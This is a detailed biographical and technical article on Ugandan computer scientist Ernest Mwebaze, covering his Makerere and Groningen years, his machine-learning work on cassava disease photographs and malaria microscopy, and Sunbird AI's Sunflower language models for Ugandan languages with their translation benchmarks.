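# Ernest Mwebaze: career and work from Makerere University to Google AI and Sunbird AI

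## Education, posts and collaborators

Ernest Mwebaze is a Ugandan computer scientist who works on machine learning and has applied it mostly to crop disease, health and Ugandan languages. Since 2019 he has been executive director of Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit he helped found. Before that he taught at Makerere University in Kampala, where he headed the artificial intelligence and data science research group (the Makerere AI lab). He has a doctorate from the University of Groningen in the Netherlands and has also worked for the United Nations and Google.

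He still held the Sunbird post in July 2026. The programme entry for his invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Tackling Social Challenges in Africa using AI and ML* (Mwebaze, 2026), gives it as his current position, and Sunbird AI's staff page lists him under the same title. He is also a co-investigator in a Ugandan project on diagnosing malaria with automated microscopes, according to *Ernest Mwebaze*, a profile page from the health data-science programme DS-I Africa.

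Most of the dates below come from Mwebaze's CV, which has years but no months. Several of the posts overlap.

| Years | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Technical manager, Uganda Chartered HealthNet |
| 2007–2018 | Lecturer, Makerere University |
| 2009–2018 | Researcher, Makerere AI lab (head from 2015) |
| 2014 | Doctorate, University of Groningen |
| 2015–2018 | Consultant data scientist, UN Pulse Lab Kampala |
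| 2018–2020 | Research scientist, Google AI, Accra |
| 2019 to present | Founding director and executive director, Sunbird AI |

### Makerere and Groningen

Mwebaze went to school in Uganda and won a free place at Makerere under a scheme that sponsored the country's 2,000 best school-leavers. In an undated interview with The Africa I Know, a website that profiles Africans in science, he said that he had wanted to study computer science, but that Uganda then taught it only as a small part of electrical engineering, under the name "light current". He took the engineering degree instead and won an award as best graduating engineering student in 2003. He went on to a master's in computer science at Makerere, which he paid for himself.

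His first job, from 2005 to 2007, was as technical manager at Uganda Chartered HealthNet, a Kampala non-governmental organisation, where he set up a mobile system for rural health workers and handled structured data from the Ministry of Health's information system. He also worked as a consultant in and around Africa on electronic data collection using handheld organisers, early smartphones and netbooks.

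Makerere hired Mwebaze as a lecturer in 2007. He taught artificial intelligence and machine learning there and at Uganda Technology and Management University, and supervised master's and doctoral students. John Quinn, who became his most constant collaborator, arrived at Makerere the same year with a new doctorate in machine learning from Edinburgh, according to Google Research's *John Quinn*. Their first joint papers date from 2010. One, with Jennifer Aduwo, was on using photographs to diagnose cassava mosaic disease, a viral disease of a staple crop. The other was on structure learning, the use of data to work out which variables influence others.

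By then both men were involved in the Makerere AI lab. Mwebaze says he started there in 2009 as a researcher in machine learning and image processing. The lab aimed to apply computational tools to problems of the developing world, and in the CV he describes its approach as a "bag-of-tools model", using whatever AI and data science offered. He became head in 2015. The lab's projects were only loosely connected, and he saw his job as supporting them and giving general technical direction, particularly to students.

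Biographies differ on Mwebaze's role in founding the lab. He told The Africa I Know that he co-founded it, under the name Data Science and AI lab, and his ICML and Sunbird biographies use the same word. But in the short biography on his own website he writes only that he "co-led" the lab, and in his CV he lists himself as researcher and head without mentioning founding. Big Data Forum's *The Future “Normal” using Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, a page announcing a keynote by Quinn, names Quinn as one of the founders. Most likely, Mwebaze and Quinn, perhaps with others, started the group around 2009 and led it together until Mwebaze became its head. That would reconcile the accounts, but the evidence that Mwebaze was a founder comes almost entirely from him or from biographies that share his wording.

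From 2014 to 2018 Mwebaze was principal investigator on a Gates Foundation project to survey and predict viral crop disease in Uganda with automated tools. Godliver Owomugisha, a research scholar at the lab from 2015 to 2020, also names him as its leader in a *Curriculum Vitae*. He had a second grant, from December 2017 to November 2018, to put the lab's smartphone tools for diagnosing disease into wider use. His American partner was Jesse Poland of Kansas State University, according to the National Academies' *Scaled deployment of smart-phone agro-applications for field based diagnosis*.

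Mwebaze did his doctorate while he held the Makerere job. *Divergence based classification and Learning Vector Quantization* lists him at both Makerere and Groningen, and Academic Tree's *Ernest Mwebaze*, which users can edit, gives his Groningen years as 2009 to 2014. Nuffic, the Dutch organisation for international education, funded him. According to Wikipedia's *Draft:Ernest Mwebaze*, an article still awaiting review, he joined Makerere as a lecturer only after the doctorate and stayed for over ten years. But he finished the doctorate in 2014 and left Makerere in 2018, so he could have been there that long only if he was teaching well before he went to Groningen, as the CV indicates.

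In *PhD students*, his list of the doctorates he has supervised, Michael Biehl records that he was Mwebaze's promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, and that Quinn was the daily supervisor. Biehl, at Groningen, specialises in classification methods that compare each new input with learned typical examples, and Mwebaze's thesis belongs to that line of work. Dutch candidates submit a list of short propositions with their thesis. In one of his, Mwebaze (2014, *Divergences for prototype-based classification and causal structure discovery*) held that success on real problems should be a significant way of validating a machine-learning algorithm. Most of his later work started from a practical problem.

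Mwebaze's link with Groningen continued after his own degree. Biehl lists him and Quinn as daily supervisors of Owomugisha, who earned a doctorate there in 2020 on modelling crop disease data in Africa and won the Groningen Engineering Center's best thesis award.

### Epidemics, MIT and the UN lab in Kampala

Around the end of his doctorate, Mwebaze worked on the mathematics of epidemics. He was a scholar and tutorial instructor at a clinic on modelling epidemiological data in Cape Town in 2013 and 2014, and a short-term research scholar at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in 2014. The Wikipedia draft connects the UCSF stay with the Ebola outbreak then under way in West Africa. His CV supports this only indirectly, by listing a 2015 paper by Wayne Enanoria and colleagues on whether the epidemic had become subcritical, meaning that each case led on average to fewer than one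 new case. The author list in the CV stops after seven names, before it reaches his, and there is no account of his part in the modelling.

Mwebaze next held a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in 2015. According to the Wikipedia draft, the scheme was Empower the Teachers, part of MIT's international programme. In 2016 the same programme gave him and MIT's Decentralized Information Group a seed grant to work on identifying viral crop disease with mobile phones, so the visit seems to have contributed to work already under way at the Makerere lab.

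From 2015 to 2018, while running the lab, Mwebaze was also a consultant data scientist at Pulse Lab Kampala, the Ugandan branch of UN Global Pulse. This United Nations initiative looks for uses of large datasets in development work. Quinn was technical lead at Pulse Lab Kampala for part of this period. Mwebaze took on the projects that needed more academic research than Pulse Lab's usual work. He analysed Facebook data, utility data and phone companies' call records.

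One of the projects estimated Kampala's daytime and nighttime populations by counting cars. Mwebaze describes it in a single phrase in his CV, without giving a method or result. The project presumably relied on commuters driving into the city in the morning and out in the evening, so that changes in the number of cars would reflect movement that a census misses because it records where people live. Such an estimate would need correcting for people who travel on foot, by minibus or by motorcycle taxi.

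Data Science Africa, which dates from the same years, trains people on the continent in data science and machine learning. In his CV, Mwebaze describes himself as a founding member of its workshop's steering committee, on which he sat from 2015 to 2020. Big Data Forum names Quinn as another founder. Mwebaze appears to have stayed involved after 2020, since he introduced himself to The Africa I Know as a member of the board. He told the same interviewer that he was most proud of the community that grew up around such efforts, many of whose members went on to careers in the field.

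### Google in Accra

In *Google AI in Ghana*, Dean and Cisse (2018) announced a Google AI research centre in Accra on 13 June 2018. They cited Data Science Africa's 2017 meeting in Tanzania as a sign of growing interest in machine learning across the continent. Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese researcher, was to lead the centre, Google's first of its kind in Africa. It would do basic research and also work with local universities and policymakers on health, agriculture and education.

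The announcement promised that the Accra centre would open later in 2018, and Google has since given 2018 as the launch year. The official opening took place on 10 April 2019, as GhanaWeb's *Google opens Africa’s first AI Research Centre in Accra* (2019) reported. Tech Labari's *Google Officially Opens Its AI Research Centre In Accra* quotes Cissé as saying at the event that the team was "already about 10 people". Staff had evidently arrived before the ceremony, which is consistent with Mwebaze dating his post from 2018.

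It is less clear what he did there. He describes his work broadly, as basic and applied research aimed at African problems. The firmest evidence is *iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge* (Mwebaze, Gebru and colleagues, 2019), a paper describing a public contest to build programs that could tell cassava diseases apart in photographs of leaves. Three of the six authors (Mwebaze, Timnit Gebru and Andrea Frome) listed Google Research as their affiliation. Two were at the Makerere AI lab and one was at Uganda's National Crops Resources Research Institute. The contest ran for about five weeks on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and drew 87 participants.

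The photographs, however, came from the Makerere lab and the crops institute, which had collected them from Ugandan farmers with money from the Gates Foundation and the American aid agency USAID. Google seems to have added staff time and perhaps a larger audience among computer-vision researchers. The subject suited the new centre, since Cissé had given crop disease diagnosis as an example of its work when he spoke to Mensah (2019) for *Google takes on 'Africa's challenges' with first AI centre in Ghana*.

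He also kept publishing with Makerere colleagues. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists three of these papers from 2020, on malaria parasites in blood smears, counting whiteflies (a cassava pest), and estimating disease density from satellite images. They date from his Google years, but it would be a stretch to count them as Google's research. The available evidence suggests that the subject of his work changed little when he took the Accra post.

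### Sunbird AI and the colleagues around it

Sunbird AI registered as a non-profit in 2019, about a year before Mwebaze left Google. His CV lists him as its executive director from that year, which means he held both posts at once. The CV doesn't give months, so the overlap could have lasted anywhere from a few weeks to almost two years, and how he divided his time is unknown. The Hewlett Foundation gave Sunbird a general support grant for 2019 to 2021, with Mwebaze as one of the principal investigators. The organisation grew out of the Makerere AI lab and aimed to put the kind of research the lab published into practical use.

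Many of the people also came from the lab. Quinn is one of Sunbird's directors. He also works for Google in Ghana, where he leads a team that uses satellite images to add buildings and roads to Google Maps, according to Sunbird's staff page. According to Google's profile of him, he is still on the Makerere faculty, but the profile is undated, which makes this the least certain of the three affiliations. *Meet our Team*, a page from the Ugandan research hub HASH, also lists him as the hub's lead for HIV and artificial intelligence. He and Mwebaze were still writing together in 2026. *John Quinn*, his author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, lists two papers by them from that year, both on Ugandan languages.

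Engineer Bainomugisha (Engineer is his first name) is the other founding director Sunbird names. He is an associate professor and chairs the computer science department at Makerere, and he has led AirQo, a project that monitors air pollution in African cities with low-cost sensors and AI. His work with Mwebaze has mainly been on language. Both co-wrote *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025), which presents Sunbird's language models.

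Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, a lecturer at Makerere and a research scientist in its AI lab, first worked with Mwebaze on cassava. She was lead author and he was last author on a 2020 paper presenting photographs of diseased cassava roots for other researchers to use. Both later worked with Quinn and Bainomugisha on a paper in *Machine Translation for African Languages* (Akera, Mukiibi and colleagues, 2022).

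Mwebaze lists himself as principal investigator, from 2018 to 2022, on a sub-award from Cornell University for building smartphone tools to help cassava breeders. Nakatumba-Nabende lists herself in the same role, for the same years, on what appears to be the same award in *Scientific Research Projects*. Mwebaze left Makerere in 2018, so a handover early in the project would explain both entries. This is a guess, but it fits with the fact that NextGen Cassava, the breeding project, interviewed her about the lab's part in the work.

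Mwebaze, Quinn, Bainomugisha and Nakatumba-Nabende have continued to work together across the two institutions. They are among the six editors of the proceedings of the AI for African Languages Conference 2025, which include *Promoting Uganda’s Major Local Languages* (2026).

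## Recognising disease from photographs

From about 2010 Mwebaze worked on using phones to recognise diseased cassava. Small farmers across much of Africa depend on this starchy root because it tolerates drought and poor soil, but viruses cut the harvest badly. Cassava mosaic disease mottles and twists the leaves, while brown streak disease yellows them along the veins and kills tissue in the root. A farmer who sees yellowing often can't tell which disease is causing it.

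### Why the diagnosis needed automating

Uganda tracked these diseases by sending experts from the National Crops Resources Research Institute around the country to score plants by eye. There were few such experts, and Quinn, Leyton-Brown and Mwebaze (2011) wrote in *Modeling and Monitoring Crop Disease in Developing Countries* that difficult transport and paper reports made the surveys slow and expensive, so they gathered too little data. Mwebaze (2015) wrote in *Automated monitoring of viral cassava disease* that it took six months to get a finished disease map. The scores were also subjective, and experts quite often disagreed about the same plant.

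Photographs also needed no translation, an advantage in Uganda, which has about 47 languages and dialects. Mwebaze pointed out in AIhub's *Interview with Ernest Mwebaze* (2023) that a farmer who describes symptoms over the phone needs an expert who speaks the same language.

A program that is less accurate than experts can still be useful if it collects more observations. Quinn and colleagues consulted the institute's director, who rated underestimating disease as about twice as bad as overestimating it. They then simulated surveys and used this weighting to score the resulting disease maps. A program that mislabelled 8% of plants produced maps as good as an expert's once it had 70–80% more observations. This is encouraging because phones are much easier to supply than experts. But the simulated mistakes were random, whereas a real program tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of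 leaf, and more photographs of that kind wouldn't average them out.

### Prototypes and distances

Mwebaze's doctoral work used learning vector quantization, in which the typical examples of each class are its prototypes. The 2011 paper by Mwebaze and colleagues applied it to cassava in these steps:

1. Software removes the background from a photograph and sorts the leaf's pixels by hue into 50 bins. Dividing each count by the total gives a histogram whose entries add up to 1.
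2. Each class (healthy or diseased) has one prototype, which is also a 50-bin histogram. It starts as the average of a random half of that class's training examples.
3. The program takes the training leaves one at a time. It moves the prototype of the leaf's own class slightly towards the leaf, and the other prototype slightly away.
4. After each move it corrects the prototypes so that no entry is negative and the entries still add up to 1.
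5. Training stops after 1,500 passes through the data. A new leaf then takes the class of the nearest prototype.

The size of each move depends on (d₁ − d₂)/(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the leaf's distance from the right prototype and d₂ its distance from the wrong one. This value is negative when the program classifies the leaf correctly, and training adjusts the prototypes to make the total over all leaves as low as possible. A plant scientist can see from the finished prototypes what the program treats as typical, which is harder with most other classifiers.

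The result depends on how the program measures distance. The usual choice is squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between the leaf x and the prototype w, bin by bin. Mwebaze and his co-authors halved it, which doesn't affect which prototype is nearest:

½ Σ(xᵢ − wᵢ)²

Their alternative was a divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The simplest one they tried was the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence:

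½ log(x²w²) − log(x·w)

Here x² is the sum of the squared entries of x, w² is the same for w, and x·w is the sum of the products of matching entries. The two measures can disagree, even with only three bins. Suppose that a leaf has the histogram x = (0.6, 0.4, 0):

| Measure | Prototype A (1, 0, 0) | Prototype B (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared Euclidean distance | 0.16 | 0.13 | B |
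| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | 0.18 | 0.34 | A |

Multiplying out the Euclidean formula to ½x² + ½w² − x·w shows why. A prototype is closer to the leaf when the two overlap more (x·w), and further away when its own sum of squares is larger (½w²). A overlaps with the leaf twice as much as B does, 0.6 against 0.3. But all of A's weight is in one bin, so its ½w² term is 0.5, compared with 0.17 for B. B is therefore closer because its weight is spread out, even though 40% of it is in a colour that the leaf doesn't have.

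The divergence has no such penalty. Doubling every entry of w adds log 2 through the first term and subtracts log 2 through the second, so the divergence stays the same. It depends only on the angle between the two histograms when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin. That angle is about 34 degrees for A and 44 degrees for B. Only data can show which measure better separates sick leaves from healthy ones.

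### The 2011 experiment

Mwebaze and colleagues tested both measures on the crops institute's photographs of 92 healthy plants and 101 with mosaic disease. They trained the program on 90% of the images, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. Test accuracy was 0.782 with Euclidean distance and 0.805 with the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence. The area under the curve rose from 0.848 to 0.867. This area is the chance that the program rates a random diseased plant as more likely to be diseased than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence belongs to a family of measures with an adjustable parameter, and the best setting gave an area of 0.888.

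It's hard to conclude much from 193 images. Each test used about 19 leaves, so a single leaf moved the score by five percentage points. The difference in accuracy between the two measures is four or five leaves out of the 193, and a new sample of the same size could easily shift either score by three points. The comparison is somewhat firmer than this suggests, because both measures were tested on the same leaves. But the 0.888 is probably too high, since the researchers chose the setting that scored best on the test leaves.

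Results on other data were mixed. The two measures performed almost identically on a standard set of breast cancer records. Mwebaze, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Divergence based Learning Vector Quantization*, had also tried them on 100 mass spectra from a lung cancer study. The divergence lowered test accuracy on the spectra from 75.7% to 69.7%, although the area under the curve rose slightly. The team expected divergences to help most when the data are naturally proportions. Both colour histograms and spectra are data of this kind, so the lower accuracy on the lung cancer spectra is some evidence against that expectation.

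The choice of image features may have mattered more than the choice of distance measure. The 2011 experiment deliberately used colour alone. Quinn and colleagues combined colour with texture, compared each leaf with its closest neighbours in the collection, and got an error rate of about 8% on 469 images. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images differ. Aduwo, Mwebaze and Quinn (2010) had already reported near-perfect results from shape and colour, but for leaves photographed under ideal conditions, which farmers' photographs rarely match.

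The second subject of the thesis was inferring causes from data. A program that predicts lung cancer from coughing will fail if something else changes how much people cough, while a cause such as smoking should remain informative. In *Causal Relevance Learning for Robust Classification under Interventions*, Mwebaze, Biehl and Quinn (2011) therefore gave extra weight to pairs of features that each predict the outcome but are unrelated to each other, a pattern that suggests two separate causes. In a simulated lung cancer dataset, the ordinary method's error rose from 19.7% to 26.2% when some variables had been tampered with, while the causal version's error was about 20% in both cases. They called this a proof of possibility and noted that their test for unrelated features could miss some relationships, such as negative correlation.

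### From survey tool to public dataset

By 2015 the Makerere AI lab had a prototype phone app for mosaic disease only and had collected over 14,000 images of diseased plants with staff from the national agricultural research organisation. Mwebaze was also working on related measurements, including the percentage of a root that brown streak disease had destroyed, which surveyors normally estimated by eye, and the number of whiteflies, the insects that spread the viruses. Surveyors counted whiteflies by turning leaves over. Tusubira, Nsumba and colleagues (2020) later tried to replace this method with photographs in *Improving In-Field Cassava Whitefly Pest Surveillance With Machine Learning*.

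The lab then asked farmers to take the pictures. According to *Mobile community sensing with smallholder farmers in a developing nation* (2019), 29 farmers, extension workers and experts sent weekly reports to an online map during a pilot in 2016 and 2017. A larger trial used an app called Adsurv. Mwebaze reported in slides for the National Academies that the team had trained 190 farmers in seven regions and received over 20,000 images. The app rewarded farmers for uploads, but he reported "a huge drop in uploads" soon after the training. Network failures were another problem.

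This work appears to be the source of the photographs for iCassava 2019, the contest Mwebaze helped run while at Google. About 200 farmers had sent in pictures over a year, all from the same type of phone. Experts from the crops institute labelled 9,436 of them, and the organisers supplied another 12,595 unlabelled. The class counts given by Mwebaze and colleagues add up to 9,430, not 9,436. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, also lists 9,430.

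| Class | Labelled images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava mosaic disease | 4,431 | 47% |
| Cassava brown streak disease | 2,406 | 26% |
| Cassava green mite damage | 1,289 | 14% |
| Cassava bacterial blight | 777 | 8% |
| Healthy | 527 | 6% |

The top three entrants each reached about 93% accuracy. All three used deep neural networks, which learn features from the images instead of relying on hand-chosen ones like the hue histogram. The winner also trained on the unlabelled images, but this added only about one percentage point. The organisers had hoped to encourage this technique because expert labels are expensive, so the small gain probably disappointed them.

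The 93% should be judged against how common each class was in the set. A program that always answered "mosaic disease" would score about 47%. Healthy leaves were so rare that a program could call every one of them diseased and still score 94% if it got all the others right. Nothing suggests the winners did this, but overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed it, and a false alarm could lead a farmer to pull up a healthy plant.

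The organisers also made the task easier than diagnosis in the field. A cassava leaf can have several diseases at once, but each photograph was labelled only with the main one. The contest ignored severity and didn't require a program small enough to run on a phone. Mwebaze and colleagues acknowledged these simplifications and promised a follow-up contest that would cover them. They also left out images on which experts had given conflicting labels. So the winning score measures agreement with experts on images whose labels were not in dispute, which are probably easier than average.

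Two years earlier, a group in Tanzania had reported the same headline accuracy, 93%, with six classes, in *Using Transfer Learning for Image-Based Cassava Disease Detection* (Ramcharan, Baranowski and colleagues, 2017). But their 2,756 photographs came from a research institute's experimental fields, and the group had screened out many leaves with more than one disease. The Ugandan pictures had dew on the leaves, poor focus and cluttered backgrounds, so they are the better test of a tool for farmers.

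### What became of the dataset

Researchers are still using the iCassava images. Albumentations' *Cassava Leaf Disease Classification* lists 4,792 competitors in a second Kaggle contest, held in 2021. That contest had 21,367 labelled images from Uganda, according to *cassava leaf disease classification*. Entrants still had to give each image one of the same five labels, despite the 2019 promise of multiple labels. In *Kaggle Leaf Disease Classification*, one of the most successful entrants listed poor image quality and wrong labels among the main difficulties.

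Google also published a ready-made cassava classifier, CropNet. It scores 0.88 on test images from the 2019 set in a demonstration by TensorFlow. Its sixth category, "unknown", is for pictures it can't classify with confidence.

In November 2026 the cassava images were being used to test learning from very few examples. In *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition*, Ye, Zhou and Zou (2026) took a model already trained on general pictures and text and gave it written descriptions of the symptoms. With 16 labelled photographs per class, or 80 in all, the method scored 79.3%. It scored 93.2% on PlantVillage, which has 38 classes but mostly shows single leaves against plain backgrounds, so field photographs of cassava evidently remain difficult.

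### Use by farmers and agencies

Testing with farmers revealed a problem that the contest couldn't. The app had to choose one of five answers for every picture, whatever it showed. When one man pointed it at his wife, it diagnosed her with cassava mosaic disease, and he concluded that it didn't work. The team rebuilt the app to recognise when a picture didn't show cassava. Mwebaze told AIhub that farmers also wanted to know what to do after a diagnosis, and that the team had added other features to help with this. A poster from Makerere University shows a chat service, a way to ask experts questions, and articles that farmers could unlock by uploading photographs.

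There is little evidence that farmers routinely use the Makerere app. The trials involved about 200 farmers, who received phones and rewards for taking part. In 2023 Mwebaze cited about 400 downloads of the lab's base model as a sign of impact, but he was referring to its value to other developers. By then he described the team's work mainly as giving farmers advice alongside the app.

Related tools have gone further, or at least there is more recent evidence of their use. Owomugisha, Mwebaze's former student and co-author, led a project at Busitema University in eastern Uganda that put a cassava app on low-cost phones. About 100 farmers took part, according to the Nordic Africa Institute (2024). The app compares each photograph with 2,756 pictures of three diseases and two kinds of pest damage. These figures match the Tanzanian dataset exactly, so the app was probably built on those images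 rather than Makerere's.

The most widely used rival seems to be PlantVillage's app, which is connected to the Tanzanian work through Peter McCloskey, a co-author of the 2017 paper. TRT World's *Farmers in East Africa use smartphones to detect crop diseases* reports that it has over 16,000 users in Kenya but only 65 in Tanzania. One Kenyan farmer said she now uproots plants when the app finds disease. But *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app)* describes a trial with 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia in which both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed green mite damage.

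There is more evidence that the government used the Makerere tools for surveys than for diagnosis. The crops institute field-tested the lab's survey system in 2011. According to CGIAR's *Big Data to the rescue for cassava disease monitoring in Uganda*, a blog post by a Makerere employee, researchers later used automated methods to score disease severity in over 25,000 images. But in his Adsurv slides, Mwebaze still listed a data dashboard for the government as a next step, and it's unclear whether the institute ever relied on the system for its regular surveys.

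Poor surveillance was still one of Uganda's major challenges in 2026, according to the agriculture ministry's head of plant quarantine. Nsubuga (2026), in *Uganda joins Africa's digital plant health revolution*, reported that the country had joined the Africa Phytosanitary Programme, a continent-wide scheme for digital pest monitoring. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported that when cassava roots began rotting in Oyam, in northern Uganda, in October, local leaders and residents checked the gardens by eye for whiteflies and other symptoms.

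A photo app, however accurate, can detect disease only after symptoms appear on the plant. Mwebaze and his colleagues therefore tried a handheld spectrometer, which clamps onto a leaf and measures how the leaf absorbs light. To analyse the readings, they returned to learning vector quantization, partly because it can show which parts of the spectrum matter most. Mwebaze told AIhub that the spectrometer could give a diagnosis perhaps six weeks earlier than photographs. The team took readings every day for about eight months, but from only about 40 plants, half of them diseased. Thousands of readings from the same plants are weak evidence of how well the method would work on other varieties or farms.

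### Malaria microscopy

Mwebaze's work on malaria addresses a problem similar to that of the cassava surveys. In the usual test, a trained technician searches a stained blood sample for parasites under a microscope, which takes time and depends on the technician's skill. Software that finds the parasites could help clinics that have a microscope but few people trained to use it. A mistake can do more harm than it does with cassava, since a missed infection may leave a patient untreated.

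His current malaria project seems to cover both diagnosis and surveillance, since DS-I Africa lists it as "Automated Mobile Microscopy for Malaria Diagnosis and Surveillance in Uganda". The Makerere lab also tried to do both with Adsurv.

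## Sunbird AI and language models for Uganda

Mwebaze founded Sunbird AI because university research tends to end with the paper. A lab shows that a method can work, but nobody has the job of turning the proof of concept into a tool that people use. For example, there is little evidence that the Makerere lab's cassava app is used routinely. Sunbird was meant to fill this gap by starting from problems that local institutions had identified.

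### Noise, electricity and farm advice

One of Sunbird's most developed projects outside language measures noise. Sunbird worked with the city authorities of Kampala and Entebbe to put up sensors that sort sounds into 19 categories. According to Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*, the project has produced a live public dashboard and an open dataset, described in the journal *Scientific Data*. Sunbird believes the dataset is the largest collection of urban sound. It also presents the results as evidence for planners and regulators, but gives no example of a decision based on them.

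Sunbird has used satellite images to help the energy ministry choose sites for mini-grids, small local networks that run on renewable power. Much of this work has been in Lamwo, a district in northern Uganda. Sunbird says data-driven planning has contributed to the district's reliable electricity supply, though a mini-grid needs more than a good site to work. If Sunbird is right, this may be its project with the most direct effect on people's lives.

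Less information is available about Sunbird's analysis of social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sunbird doesn't include it among its featured projects, and it's unclear whether health officials acted on the findings.

A Sunbird project with Amara Hub, a non-profit in northern Uganda, lets farmers get and share advice by speaking their own language. It is meant for people who can't read well enough to use text-based tools and who rarely see an agricultural adviser. Sunbird says the system has been built but doesn't say how many people use it.

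### Funders and partners

The Hewlett Foundation, which gave Sunbird its early general grant, has also funded its language work since 2020, when that work began. Canada's International Development Research Centre later joined Hewlett in funding the Sunflower models. The language project first produced a collection of 25,000 sentences translated into Acholi, Ateso, Luganda, Lugbara and Runyankole. Sunbird used such data to build a translation system for these five languages, and has since added Rutooro, Runyoro and Swahili to the collection.

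Sunbird's main government partner for this work is the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance. The two have a five-year agreement to add translation to the information system of the Parish Development Model, a national programme for households that live off subsistence farming and similar work. Most people in these households don't speak English, so they struggle to follow official information or reply to it. Sunbird says it is providing the technology, but it hasn't said how many messages the system has translated.

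In July 2022 Sunbird also signed an agreement with Centenary Technology Services (Cente-Tech), part of the Ugandan group that includes Centenary Bank. Mwebaze wanted to use Cente-Tech's reach into hospitals and schools, according to Publicist East Africa's *Cente-Tech, Sunbird AI partner to deploy Artificial Intelligence in Uganda*. UBC's *Centenary to deploy Artificial Intelligence across Uganda with strategic partnership* reports that Cente-Tech's chief executive called the agreement a framework for a partnership. The agreement is therefore evidence that the companies intended to work together, but there is little to show which tools, if any, reached a hospital or school through it.

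### Why cover one country's languages together

Sunflower is Sunbird's attempt to cover nearly all of Uganda's roughly 40 languages in one model. Large AI companies usually choose which languages to add based on number of speakers, available text and potential revenue. ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages in 2025, while Africa alone has more than 2,000. Akera and colleagues argue that most of the world's languages will wait a long time under this system, and that different teams should build models for their own regions.

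They argue that neighbouring languages often share grammar, vocabulary and cultural concepts, so text in one can help a model learn another that has little text of its own. They also argue that a local team can get printed books and radio recordings that aren't online, and that its members speak the languages well enough to notice quickly when the model makes mistakes.

The linguistic argument has limits even within Uganda. Sunbird AI's *SALT-31*, which describes its translation test set, lists 17 Bantu languages, nine Nilotic and five Central Sudanic. Luganda text should help with Lusoga, a close relative, but much less obviously with Lugbara, which belongs to a different family. The team didn't train a comparison model on the same text plus languages from elsewhere, so its results can show that Sunflower works, but not how much of the success comes from grouping the languages by region.

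### How Sunbird built Sunflower

In October 2025, the team released Sunflower 14B and Sunflower 32B, which have about 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Both are built on Qwen 3, an openly available language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Sunbird didn't have to train a model from scratch.

The team first collected text from web pages, existing datasets, dictionaries, proverbs and folklore, and scanned out-of-print books, textbooks and language guides. It transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from the local radio station Simba FM, using speech recognition software it had adapted to ten Ugandan languages. It also matched Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse, although some of the translations use archaic forms.

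For some languages with little text, the team used a separate program to translate English sentences into them. This improved early versions of Sunflower but left machine translation errors in some of the training text. After removing duplicates and unnecessary detail, the team had about 750 million characters, or very roughly 1,500 novels.

The next step was continued pretraining. The model predicts each next word fragment in the new text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct fragment more likely. This teaches it vocabulary, grammar and some facts about Uganda. The team mixed in sample conversations so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to follow instructions.

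The final run for the 32B model took about eight hours on eight high-end Nvidia chips. At a rental price of a few dollars per chip per hour, it would have cost a few hundred dollars, not counting earlier trials. Collecting the text would probably be the main expense for another country that wanted to copy the method.

Instruction tuning then taught the model to follow users' requests. Akera and colleagues report using 2,347 translation examples and 726 general ones, each pairing a request with a good answer. They trained the model only on the answers because it otherwise tended to repeat the request. They also combined unrelated requests into single conversations because early versions kept referring to the previous question after the user had changed the subject.

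The tuned model translated well but handled conversation poorly, getting stuck in repetition and making up facts. The team addressed this with preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In one pair, the better answer gives the title of the king of Buganda as Kabaka and the worse one gives it as Mwami. In another, the worse answer repeats a single phrase over and over. Continuing ordinary training on the better answers at the same time made the process more stable.

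### The translation test

To test the models, the team had a language model write 100 English sentences, five for each of 20 situations such as a doctor's appointment, a bank transaction or a local council meeting. Professional translators put them into 31 languages, all those for which the team could find a translator. Mwebaze co-authored *SALT-31*, the paper that presents this test set.

The main score was chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the human version. Here it runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better. It suits languages that build long words out of many parts. If the human translator wrote "okukola" and the model wrote "kukola", a score based on whole words would give no credit, while chrF would give most of the credit.

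| Model | Into English (chrF) | From English (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | 0.435 | 0.357 |
| Sunflower 14B | 0.419 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 |
| Grok-3 | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.308 | 0.237 |

Akera and colleagues report the best result in 24 of the 31 languages when they average the two directions, but they credit this to the 32B model in one place and the 14B model in another. Their scores for individual languages suggest that the figure is for the 14B model, which beats all four rivals in 24 languages, while the 32B model does so in 25. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B* (2025) notes that the larger model's public description also gives both numbers.

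The 32B model lost in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Luganda, which have many speakers, and in Kupsabiny, Pokot and Kwamba, where every model did badly. Its advantage was greatest in languages between these extremes, such as Lugbara, where it averaged 0.42 against 0.22 for Gemini. In Luganda, the most widely spoken language in Uganda, Gemini scored slightly higher, with 0.60 against 0.58.

The 32B model beat all four rivals in 27 languages when translating from English, but in only 19 when translating into it. Its lead when translating from English also depends on the score used. On BLEU, which counts matching sequences of whole words on a scale of 0 to 100, Sunflower 14B got 7.9, Gemini 7.8 and Sunflower 32B 7.6. Sunflower seems to get closer to the right word forms, but none of these models often produces the same phrases as a human translator.

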